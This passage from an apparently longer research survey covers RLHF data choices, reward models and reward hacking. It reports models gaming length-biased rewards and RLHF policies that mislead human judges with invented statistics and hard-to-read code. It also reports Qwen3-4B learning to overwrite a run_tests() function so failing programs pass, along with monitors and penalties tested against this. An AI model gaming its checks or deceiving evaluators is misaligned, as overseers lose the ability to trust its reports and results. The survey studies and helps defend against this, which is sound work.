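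Longer supervised training made the models more specialised. In a separate DNA experiment, accuracy on familiar problems rose from 0.68 after one pass to about 0.90 after sixteen. On unfamiliar problems it peaked at about 0.73 after two to four passes and fell to 0.68 by the thirty-second. Fesser and colleagues point out that a pass of reinforcement learning takes more computation than a supervised pass, so their comparison of eight-pass schedules does not give both methods equal computation.

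The advice may reverse when computation is the scarce resource. *Balancing the Budget* recommends a larger share for preference data as the annotation budget grows, but *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that a larger computing budget for fine-tuning shifts the best split towards supervised training. In the same model, better pretraining and noisier intermediate labels shift it towards reinforcement learning.

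### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Much of this research relies on language models in place of paid annotators. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this substitution in *AlpacaFarm*. They prompted language models in 13 different ways to imitate annotators with different tastes, and flipped a quarter of the answers at random to imitate inconsistency. A thousand simulated comparisons cost $6, compared with $300 for human ones.

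They started with a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. They collected 10,000 comparisons of its responses and trained it further with several methods. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's responses to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. For methods that use preferences, the training data and judges are simulated in the middle column and human in the last.

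| Training | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| 10,000 demonstrations, then imitation of the preferred responses | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| 10,000 demonstrations, then best of 1,024 responses | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| 10,000 demonstrations, then PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 10,000 demonstrations, since the raw LLaMA model won only 6.5 percent of human comparisons against Davinci003. Another 42,000 demonstrations brought little or no benefit. Because Davinci003 had written the demonstrations, a model that imitated it perfectly would have won about half the time. Only the PPO model clearly exceeded that with human judges.

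The third row helps to separate the effect of preference judgements from the effect of extra text. Each preference pair contains a preferred response, which could serve as another demonstration. Imitating those responses did not improve the model, but using a reward model trained on the same comparisons did. An unknown part of that gain comes from length, since both human and simulated judges preferred longer responses. Responses averaged 278 characters before preference training and 570 with best-of-16 sampling, and PPO made them longer still.

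Overoptimisation appeared with both human feedback and the 13 noisy annotators. With human feedback, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. Overoptimisation did not appear when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the preferences, although its preferences matched the human majority 65 percent of the time, about as often as another person's did (66 percent). A researcher who used only this prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer.

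Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency. A new human judgement differed from the majority of three others 35 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the noisy simulation and 10 percent for the single prompt. Inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which gives a policy more errors to exploit. But noise can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with noise-free labels.

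The simulation that best reproduced this failure also produced worse training data. The PPO model trained on its noisy simulated preferences won 43 percent of comparisons judged by humans, slightly below its starting point, while the PPO model trained on preferences from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50 percent.

AlpacaFarm is now mostly of historical interest. Its automatic judge led to AlpacaEval, an evaluation with a slightly different simulated annotator, and libraries such as TRL have replaced its training code. Researchers still simulate annotators, but without AlpacaFarm's deliberate noise. For example, Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to create their mathematics data. Research that relies on one consistent labeller may therefore underestimate how soon overoptimisation begins with human labels.

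### Why would a reward model help?

In AlpacaFarm's simulation, DPO did exactly as well as PPO. But many other experiments favour training a reward model and then using it to score the policy's own new text. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found this puzzling because the extra stage can lose information from the human comparisons but cannot add any. The reward model learns from those comparisons, and the policy's new text contains no human judgements.

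Under ideal conditions the extra stage achieves nothing. Suppose a policy $\pi$ acts as its own reward model and gives each text the score $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. If training maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, the ideal policy gives each text a probability proportional to $\exp(r)$, and

$$\exp(\log \pi(y \mid x)) = \pi(y \mid x).$$

Swamy and colleagues prove that training a policy directly on comparisons has the same solution as first training a reward model and then optimising its rewards, if policies and reward models can represent the same set of rewards and optimisation is perfect. For example, suppose direct training produces a policy that gives one summary a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4. Turning these probabilities into rewards and optimising the rewards gives 0.6 and 0.4 again.

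Real training gave a different result. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same human comparisons, the same starting model and DPO for both routes. In the direct route, the policy was trained with DPO on the human comparisons. In the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the policy was trained with DPO on the highest and lowest. GPT-4o preferred the two-stage policy's summaries more often. A round of two-stage training, with no new human data, also improved a policy already trained by the direct route. To check that the policy was not merely exploiting GPT-4o, the researchers measured the training objective, which had also improved.

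They then tested several explanations. If the policy's own text were useful as extra practice, more of it should help, but nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no difference. If reward models benefited from more varied comparisons, their advantage should disappear with narrow data, but it remained when all the comparisons came from one model. Reward models did predict held-out preferences better than policies used as their own reward models, but this doesn't explain why they learn better from the same data.

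They argue that judging can be easier to learn than writing. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A neural network may need fewer examples to learn the simpler judging rule, even if it is large enough to represent either. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that score best under some simple judging rule, while direct training has to search among all policies.

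This explanation predicts that the advantage will shrink when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction in two ways:

- **Shorter summaries.** With summaries of only two words, writing becomes almost as simple as judging. Two-stage training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
- **A more complicated reward.** When ROUGE-L supplied the preferences, a perfect judge would have had to know the reference summary for every post, and anything that knew it could simply copy it out. Two-stage training brought no improvement.

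The advantage was 10 to 12 points with ordinary summaries, regardless of what fraction of the comparisons was used. It should eventually disappear with enough data, but the dataset was apparently too small to show this.

Both tests came out as predicted, though other explanations remain possible. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to estimate how closely a summary matched a reference it was not given. If its estimates were poor, two-stage training would have failed whether or not the theory is right.

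As further support, reward models much smaller than the policy selected the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models the same size as the policy. This is compatible with Gao's finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit, because a small model may rank ordinary summaries well but still score strange ones too highly.

The theory would also help explain why the film-review task needed so few labels, since recognising praise is much easier than writing a suitable continuation.

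### How far a few demonstrations can go

The best-known evidence that a small set of demonstrations can work well is *LIMA* (2023), which describes a model fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples and no preference data. Judges tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of Alpaca 65B, which had 52 times as much training data. They also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of Davinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, but by a smaller margin. Google's Bard did better than LIMA, but judges preferred its response only 42 percent of the time, and the other comparisons were ties or wins for LIMA.

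The result for Alpaca suggests that the choice of demonstrations can matter more than their number. The result for Davinci003 is harder to interpret because it and LIMA started from different base models. It also doesn't show how adding preference data would have affected LIMA. After training on 1,000 examples, LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but it was more likely to fail when the harmful intent was only implied.

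Later studies also found that the first demonstrations help most. In AlpacaFarm, adding demonstrations beyond 10,000 brought little further benefit. In the biology experiments, a single pass over more protein examples improved performance, but the gains became marginal after roughly 40 to 60 percent of the 20,000 available. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gains from demonstrations followed a power law, so performance keeps improving, but each step takes far more data than the last. For instance, if the error rate fell with the fourth root of the number of demonstrations, halving it would take 16 times as many.

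LIMA's success is therefore compatible with the budget studies. A small set of demonstrations can teach a pretrained model the form of a good response, and once the model has learned that form, preference data becomes a better use of the budget.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also be used to train a reward model, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The model learns to score human demonstrations above other behaviour, and the policy then trains on that reward. The method needs no preference labels because it assumes that the human text is better.

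SPIN, a method from 2024, does something similar without a separate reward model. It treats each demonstration as the preferred response and the policy's own attempt as the rejected one, then trains on the pair much as DPO does. Swamy and colleagues prove that in a simplified version, with a linear loss, the attempts contribute nothing on average. Their contribution to the update is proportional to

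$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1. What remains is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. SPIN's usual loss is not linear, so the proof does not rule out a benefit from the full method.

A separately trained reward model can avoid this result for the same reason it can help with preference data. If the rule behind the demonstrations is simpler than the behaviour, a reward model may learn it from fewer examples. Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods did better than plain imitation. Assuming that human text is always better also creates a risk, because a reward model could learn to recognise superficial signs of human writing, such as typical length or punctuation, and the policy could raise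 its reward by copying them.

### Prompts as a third kind of data

Reinforcement learning requires prompts for the policy to respond to, which cost far less to collect than demonstrations or judgements. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to improve ByteDance's models by adding 5 million prompts to an existing set of 1 million. Performance did not improve, and it declined after peaking at around 3,500 training steps.

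Reward hacking was a likely reason. The researchers' generative reward model compared each response with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning that the two were equally good. About 90 percent of the new prompts led to scores above 0.5. The researchers read the responses and found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

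They therefore kept only the 10 percent of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects, and trained again from the beginning. They call this selection method Pre-PPO. Keeping 20 or 50 percent gave worse results. The method takes a lot of computation because it requires an initial PPO run to obtain the scores, so they selected prompts with a model of about 25 billion parameters and reused the selection for one of about 150 billion.

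They also combined different kinds of reward and recorded when test scores stopped improving with each.

| Reward | What it checks | When improvement stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Whether a program runs correctly or an answer is right | Still improving at the end |
| Generative reward model with a correct answer | How the response compares with the known answer | About step 2,800 |
| Generative reward model without one | How the response compares with the best of several from the supervised model | About step 2,100 |

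A verifier leaves the model less to exploit, so Shen and colleagues began with coding prompts, then added mathematics, and introduced the remaining subjects last. They hoped the model would learn as much as possible from reliable rewards before it started hacking the others. The table does not isolate the effect of the reward, however, because each kind of reward scored different tasks, and creative writing might stop improving sooner than coding under any reward.

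The second problem the researchers describe is that a policy's responses to the same prompt become more alike as training continues, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer differences to learn from. They generated five responses per prompt and measured how many edits separated them. On creative tasks without a correct answer, the reward model responded mainly to large differences between responses and missed small ones. Verifiers and reward models given a correct answer could distinguish responses that were nearly identical. The researchers suspect that learning from large differences too early makes small ones harder to learn later. With their prompt selection and ordering, responses stayed more varied in creative writing but became less varied in mathematics and coding.

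The improvements were small. On the harder of two automatic test sets, the larger model's score rose from 34.0 to 35.4, and prompt selection alone accounted for 1.1 points of that gain. Its score from human evaluators rose from 64.4 to 67.6 (p = 0.01), although among the five subjects only science and mathematics showed a significant gain. Shen and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the easier test set, so these figures compare the two methods at their peaks and leave out any later decline.

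## Do human judges catch what automatic scores miss?

Sifa and colleagues collected human ratings partly to check whether GRUE's metrics ranked training methods as people would. The two rankings mostly matched. Where they differed, the raters may have noticed reward hacking that the metrics missed, or the ratings may have been too noisy to rank the methods reliably.

### How noisy were the ratings?

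Sifa and colleagues selected their raters through a qualifying round, in which crowdworkers judged 600 film-review continuations and one of the researchers rated 17 to set a standard. They kept workers who seldom disagreed strongly with the others and who stayed within one point of the researcher. These workers still gave the same text quite different marks.

Krippendorff's alpha compares two kinds of disagreement:

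$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

In the version for numerical scales, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same text, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, $D_e$ is 2. An alpha of 0.2, typical for the film reviews, then means $D_o$ is 1.6. Two people rating the same text would typically differ by about 1.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for unrelated texts.

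Averaging three ratings of each text helps, but not enough to make individual scores dependable. The share of variation that reflects real differences between texts rises from $\alpha$ to

$$\frac{3\alpha}{1+2\alpha} = \frac{0.6}{1.4} \approx 0.43,$$

so more than half of the variation is still noise.

The alphas are also low partly because each one covers 100 continuations from a single source. If a model's continuations are all about equally positive, $D_e$ is small and alpha is low even when the raters are careful. The highest alpha, 0.31, was for the sentiment of the human-written continuations, which came from both positive and negative reviews and so gave raters clearer differences to agree on. The raters may therefore have been better at telling good models from bad ones than an alpha of 0.2 suggests.

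### Two disagreements, or one?

According to the paper's main text, automatic metrics ranked supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO above supervised fine-tuning alone on all five tasks that people rated, but the raters reversed that order on two of them. Sifa and colleagues suggest that the raters may have caught reward hacking that the metrics did not detect.

Their summary table gives a different count. It records whether adding reinforcement learning to a supervised model improved the results:

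| Task | Better by automatic metrics? | Better by human ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Yes | Yes |
| Sentences from given words (CommonGen) | Yes | No |
| News summaries | Yes | Yes |
| Table descriptions (ToTTo) | Yes | Yes |
| Casual conversation | No | No |

On conversation, reinforcement learning didn't help by either human ratings or automatic metrics. The table combines PPO with NLPO, which might explain why it differs from the text. Otherwise, CommonGen is the only task with a real difference between the human ratings and the metrics.

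On CommonGen, the automatic metrics moved in different directions. Sifa and colleagues trained the warm-started PPO policy on six rewards. On the official test set, coverage of the given words and two ROUGE scores rose with every reward, but SPICE, the task's naturalness metric, fell with every reward, and CIDEr fell with five of the six. The drop in SPICE was consistent with the human ratings, which were slightly lower for the PPO text on common sense. Looking at each metric separately would have given a reason to doubt the improvement even without human ratings.

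Chance could also have produced the reversals. If PPO's true advantage on every task were half the standard error of the measured gap, the measured gap would have the wrong sign about 31 percent of the time on any one task, and on at least two of five tasks about half the time. The overall human ranking also suggests that the differences are small, because it places supervised training followed by NLPO above supervised training alone, but supervised training followed by PPO no higher than supervised training alone. NLPO and PPO had produced very similar scores after a warm start.

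More ratings would reduce the noise, but to show that the policy was hacking its reward, researchers would need ratings from several points in training to see whether quality fell as the reward rose.

Sifa and colleagues concluded that automatic scores usually match human judgments once the text is natural enough, but they don't say how natural it has to be. The outputs they studied were at most a few sentences long.

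### Word overlap on long answers

On long answers, overlap and similarity scores can miss differences that are obvious to a reader. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an early draft by Liang, Li and colleagues from the University of Maryland, gives an example. The prompt was "Sign the petition to save The Exorcist! Respond in 66 words." The reference answer was an appeal to save a cancelled television series. One model response took 688 words and objected that a petition cannot save a work of fiction. The other was an enthusiastic 58-word appeal.

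| Score | 688-word response | 58-word response |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| General reward model | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |

If the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, has $L$ words, and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual balanced ROUGE-L score is

$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

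With a 66-word reference, a score of 0.08 for the short response implies about five shared words. A score of 0.06 for the long one implies about 23, many of them probably words such as "the" and "to". The long response matched more words because it was longer, but its length also lowered its score, and neither effect has much to do with whether it is a good appeal.

BERTScore, which compares meaning, gave the worse response a slightly higher score, perhaps because both responses were fluent and on the same subject. It cannot check the word limit because it does not use the prompt.

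A small error like this can have a large effect in GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group. If a group contained only these two responses, their advantages would be +1 and −1 whichever score supplied the reward. BERTScore's 0.02 gap favoring the worse response would therefore affect training as strongly as PrefBERT's 0.37 gap favoring the better one.

PrefBERT is the Maryland researchers' own reward model, so they had good reason to choose an example that made it look good. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) provide a broader test in the finished paper, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They trained Qwen models with GRPO on questions from Reddit, general instructions and long-form writing tasks. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters and learned from 19,000 human-style quality ratings to score a response against a reference. The general reward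 model has 3 billion parameters and learned from preference pairs.

GPT-4 judged the models on the full test set. Four of the paper's authors then rated responses to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names. The table shows average ratings out of 5 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Reward in training | Words per response | GPT-4 rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
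| ROUGE-L | 182 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 180 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| General reward model | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

GPT-4 rated the models lower after training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore. The drop was larger for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore. But the human raters, who judged only the larger model, found it about as good as before. If each response received one rating with a standard deviation of a point, a gap of 0.1 is within the noise. The ROUGE-trained model repeated itself more, with 8.6 percent repeated word pairs against 4.7 percent, and often gave generic definitions when the prompt asked it to sort or compare things. The evidence that overlap rewards fail to improve long answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make them worse.

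PrefBERT's human score is uncertain. Its overall average of 3.36 is lower than its average on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6), which is impossible if the overall figure combines them. The ratings also may not have been blind, even though the model names were hidden. The PrefBERT-trained model used Markdown formatting in 81 percent of its responses, compared with 29 percent for the starting model, so its developers may well have recognised its style.

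### Longer answers and higher rewards

GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed most about the policy trained with the general reward model. During training, its reward rose with the length of its responses. By step 60 the policy was using all 1,024 tokens it was allowed, and the reward levelled off because the responses could not get any longer. GPT-4 rated this policy the best of the trained models, although the instructions GPT-4 was given listed conciseness among the criteria. The human raters placed it well below the starting model.

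Li and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute GPT-4's high rating to its tendency to rate long responses higher. Human raters also complained that the responses were incomplete. If the token limit cut many of them off, part of the low human rating would be due to the limit rather than the extra length.

Singhal and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recount in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a policy against a reward model built from Stack Exchange votes, and the policy learned to write long responses of lower quality.

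Researchers can estimate how much of a reward gain comes from length by comparing responses of similar length before and after training. In an invented example, 80 percent of responses are short before training. Short responses average 0.40 and long ones 0.60, for an overall average of 0.44. After training, 80 percent are long, and the averages are 0.45 for short responses, 0.65 for long ones and 0.61 overall. The overall reward has risen by 0.17, but only by 0.05 within each length group. The other 0.12, about 70 percent of the gain, comes from the model writing long responses more often.

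This calculation doesn't show whether the longer responses are better. People also preferred longer responses in AlpacaFarm, but an increase from about 50 words to 100 is much smaller than one from 194 to 710. As in Gao and colleagues' example, a reward model may apply a preference for length to answers far longer than any it was trained on.

The simplest control is a deduction for each word:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \times \text{number of words in } y.$$

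In the petition example, the general reward model scored the 688-word response 0.15 higher than the 58-word one. The deduction would reverse that order if $\lambda$ were above $0.15/630$, or about 0.00024 per word. At that rate, a 500-word answer to a question that needs 500 words would lose 0.12, almost as much as the gap the deduction was meant to correct. A fixed deduction per word is therefore also a crude way to account for length. With a token limit, the policy can still write up to the limit, as this one did.

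PrefBERT kept responses much shorter without any deduction for length. It was trained on ratings of complete responses and compared each new one with a reference, so extra length did not reliably earn a higher score. But the two reward models differed in size, training data and access to a reference, and the experiment does not show which difference mattered most.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

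Readers can easily see that an answer is too long, but they have more trouble spotting one that is well argued and wrong. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes such answers more common, using two tasks where they could check correctness independently.

In the reading task, the policy received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on human judgements of such arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. In the programming task, the policy had to write programs that would pass a set of tests, 34 on average, but the reward required it to pass only the two easiest. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

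The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO, then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the answers. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and the judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

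The policies became barely more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. The false positive rate in the table is how often people accepted a wrong answer on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Human error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
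| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5 percent on a yes-or-no question is worse than chance. The task was hard even before RLHF, because readers had three minutes for a passage that would take about a quarter of an hour to read at 250 words a minute. They had to rely heavily on the argument.

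The figures also show which kind of mistake increased. Let $a$ be the increase in wrong answers accepted and $b$ the increase in right answers rejected, both as shares of all answers. If the policy's accuracy stays the same, approval rises by $a - b$ and the error rate by $a + b$. For programming, $a$ is 14.35 points and $b$ is close to zero, so nearly all the extra mistakes were faulty programs that people accepted. For the first reading reward, $a$ is 10.8 points and $b$ is 4.8, so these readers also became worse at recognising correct answers.

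Error rates rose after RLHF for 71 to 90 percent of the individual judges, depending on the setting. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the rise. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness, the policies did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

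After RLHF, the model trained on the reading task argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, in one case making up economic statistics that a reader cited as the reason for agreeing. Programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied more on testing. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but it was easier to reject because its error was in a clearly separated function.

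Wen and colleagues then tried an automatic detector, a probe that uses a model's internal activations to classify its outputs. This kind of probe was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it was not much better than guessing on the RLHF policies.

### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues say standard RLHF can cause this result without any intention to mislead. Other researchers, who had planned to build on the experiment, examined its code and disputed this. In the reading task, the training software cut each passage to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. The researchers checked with GPT-4o and found that most questions could not be answered from what remained. When they repeated the training, the policy settled on one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98 percent of the time. The reward models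 had no access to the passage.

Under these conditions the policy had little room to become more accurate, but it could still learn to argue better. The critics reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that could process the whole passage, gave the reward model the passage too, and had the policy reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward.

The missing text explains only part of the result. When the critics cut the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy was much lower, yet it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step must also have made a difference, but the critics did not test them separately.

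The original team replied that popular training libraries often truncate text and that many companies cannot afford to train on long documents. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended but accepted that the boundary is debatable.

Their defence is more convincing for the reward model than for the policy. People who judge AI systems often lack information they need, but that doesn't justify hiding the passage from the system that has to answer. The paper also doesn't mention either restriction, so readers could easily mistake the set-up for ordinary RLHF.

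The critics examined only one of the three settings in depth and did not repeat the human study. Their result casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such a policy, but people did accept more wrong answers from the policies that Wen and colleagues trained. The criticism also applies less to the programming result. The software cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions, and the critics themselves doubted that this explained most of the effect. The more important limitation of the programming result is that the reward depended on passing two easy tests, so it left out most of what makes a program correct.

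A direct test would train the policy on complete passages, give the reward model access to the same passages, and have people judge the policy's answers. If false positives still rose, truncation could not be the cause.

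## What can be learned by planting loopholes on purpose?

Wen and colleagues had a full set of tests to check people's verdicts against, so they could count the faulty programs that people accepted. Researchers can go further and build the flaw into the task themselves. They then know before training starts what an exploit looks like, and a short program can check every output for it without anyone having to judge, for example, how much praise is too much for a film review.

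Most of these experiments take their reward from tests or game rules, which are easier to control than rewards learned from human preferences. A program either returns the right values or it doesn't, so the researcher can calculate a reliable gold reward for every output. The researcher can also fix the flaw and train a second model on the repaired task. A reward model that overrates long answers can't be repaired this way, because it learned the flaw from preference data and there is no written rule to correct.

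### Counting exploits

One way to measure reward hacking is to score each output with both a flawed check and a sound one, then count the outputs that pass only the flawed check. The research group EleutherAI trained models while scoring their outputs this way. In its *Investigating reward hacking*, the average gap between the two scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and no run within the group's budget produced much hacking, so a known flaw does not guarantee that a model will find it.

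Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that the weaker tests had missed. The gap between two scores measures undeserved reward, whatever its cause. To count a particular exploit, researchers also need a detector for it.

Planting loopholes gives up some realism. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, point out that most known cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical. Researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of, and they also decide how easy those flaws are to find, so the measured rate of hacking depends on their decisions as well as on the model.

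Some designs make the exploit very hard to miss. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect and gave the model hints in the prompt about ways to pass them. A model that uses these hints may simply be following what looks like an instruction.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compares models that researchers have made to misbehave with animals that biologists study in place of humans. Biologists can check whether a result in mice holds in people, but researchers can't yet check their results against the future AI systems they want to learn about.

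### A test function that the model can overwrite

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a programming task with a flaw that a researcher could easily introduce by accident. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, writes programs for medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The software then checks each program by calling a function named `run_tests()`. If the program defines its own `run_tests()`, that version replaces the original and can approve any program.

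The team first ran a smaller set of experiments on this task, with three training runs for each main condition. The prompt included the test function's name but not the fact that the model could replace the function. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned 0.5. The model could therefore earn the full reward with either a correct program or an exploit.

The software kept the original tests, so it could classify every answer. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's own version of the tests but failed the originals. A correct answer that also replaced the tests counted as an attempted hack.

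Before training, only 0.09 percent of answers were hacks or attempted hacks. In every observed run without an intervention, the model learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps. In evaluation, it hacked 79 percent of the time, and another 14 percent of its answers were correct but replaced the tests anyway. The researchers renamed the test function for evaluation, so the model had learned to do more than write one memorised name. A baseline model trained on the same problems with the loophole closed hacked about 0 percent of the time.

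The model may have misunderstood what the test function was for. To check, the researchers explained in the prompt that the function raises an error when a program fails. In a single run with this prompt, the hacking rate fell from 79 percent to about 21 percent. Confusion may therefore account for some of the original hacking, but the model still used the exploit in some cases after the function was explained.

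The researchers trained the model with GRPO, which helps explain why such a rare behaviour could take over. Suppose 15 of the 16 answers to a problem fail and earn 0.5 each, while one replaces the tests and earns 3.5. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.73, so the exploit's advantage is

$$\hat A = \frac{3.5 - 0.69}{0.73} \approx 3.9,$$

compared with about −0.26 for each of the others. On a problem that the model can't solve, the exploit is the only answer that training reinforces. The film-review policy had a more gradual route, because each bit of extra praise could raise its sentiment score slightly.

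A KL penalty offers less protection here than it did on film reviews. Wong and colleagues included one in their runs, and the model still learned the exploit. Raising the share of answers that replace the tests from 0.09 to 93 percent requires a KL divergence of at least

$$0.93\ln\frac{0.93}{0.0009} + 0.07\ln\frac{0.07}{0.9991} \approx 6.3$$

per answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, this change would cost about 0.63 points, while a successful exploit adds 3. The film-review reward, by contrast, could add at most 1.

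### Penalising, screening and prompting

The team used monitors to flag suspected hacks during training and tried two ways of handling flagged answers. A penalty subtracts 3 points from a flagged answer, which cancels the reward for passing. Screening removes flagged answers from the batch so they don't affect the update. The table shows the results for four monitors. Programming ability is the share of problems solved when the loophole is closed.

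| Monitor | As a penalty | For screening | Programming ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests, always right | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking | Above the no-loophole baseline |
| Original tests with some verdicts flipped at random | 15% hacking on average with a 90%-accurate monitor; one of three runs hacked | Less effective than the penalty | Fell with accuracy, more under the penalty |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0% hacking | One of three runs hacked | Better than with the language-model judge |
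| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Reduced hacking | Two of three runs hacked | Much reduced |

The top row shows that a model can learn to program on a flawed task without learning the exploit, if the monitor makes no mistakes. It is unclear why these models did better than the baseline, which had no loophole to exploit.

A little hacking remained even with perfect screening. The screen removed answers that hacked but kept correct answers that also replaced the tests. Training kept rewarding these, so the model replaced the tests more often, sometimes when its program was wrong.

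Inoculation prompting adds a prompt during training that encourages the model to exploit the task. The researchers remove that prompt for evaluation, hoping the model has learned to use the exploit only when the prompt is present. This gave modest protection on average, but the results varied greatly between runs, and the prompt that worked best also reduced programming ability the most.

An imperfect monitor changes what pays. Suppose it gives the right verdict a fraction $a$ of the time and its mistakes are random. With the points used in this task, the average rewards are

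$$\text{hack: } 0.5 + 3(1-a), \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3p - 3(1-a),$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model solves the problem. Hacking pays better whenever $p$ is below $2(1-a)$. With a 90-percent-accurate monitor, a hack earns 0.8 on average, which beats an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less than 20 percent of the time. The difficulty of the problems therefore matters as well as the monitor, and Wong and colleagues did find less hacking when they included easier problems.

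The averages don't predict what a single run will do. In most runs, hacking either stayed near zero or rose to between 40 and 60 percent of answers. The only penalised run in which it exceeded 20 percent used the 90-percent-accurate monitor, although the calculation gives hacking a larger advantage with the 70-percent-accurate one. With three runs per condition, chance differences in when the model first finds the exploit can easily reverse the ranking of two monitors.

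The larger study used ten runs per condition. A probe trained on examples of this particular loophole continued to suppress hacking, but the model still hacked in most runs when the monitor was a language model or a probe trained on other kinds of data. The successful probe depended on examples that were available because the loophole had been planted, whereas a developer who doesn't know about a loophole has no examples of it to train on.

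Wong and colleagues also planted loopholes in tasks where the model writes ordinary prose. In one, it answers medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. It earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. This imitates a fault of learned rewards, which may favour agreement because people like it, but the reference answers let researchers count how often the model agrees with a wrong diagnosis. In another task, the model writes short biographies and can raise its score by adding false claims.

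### Hacks hidden in text games

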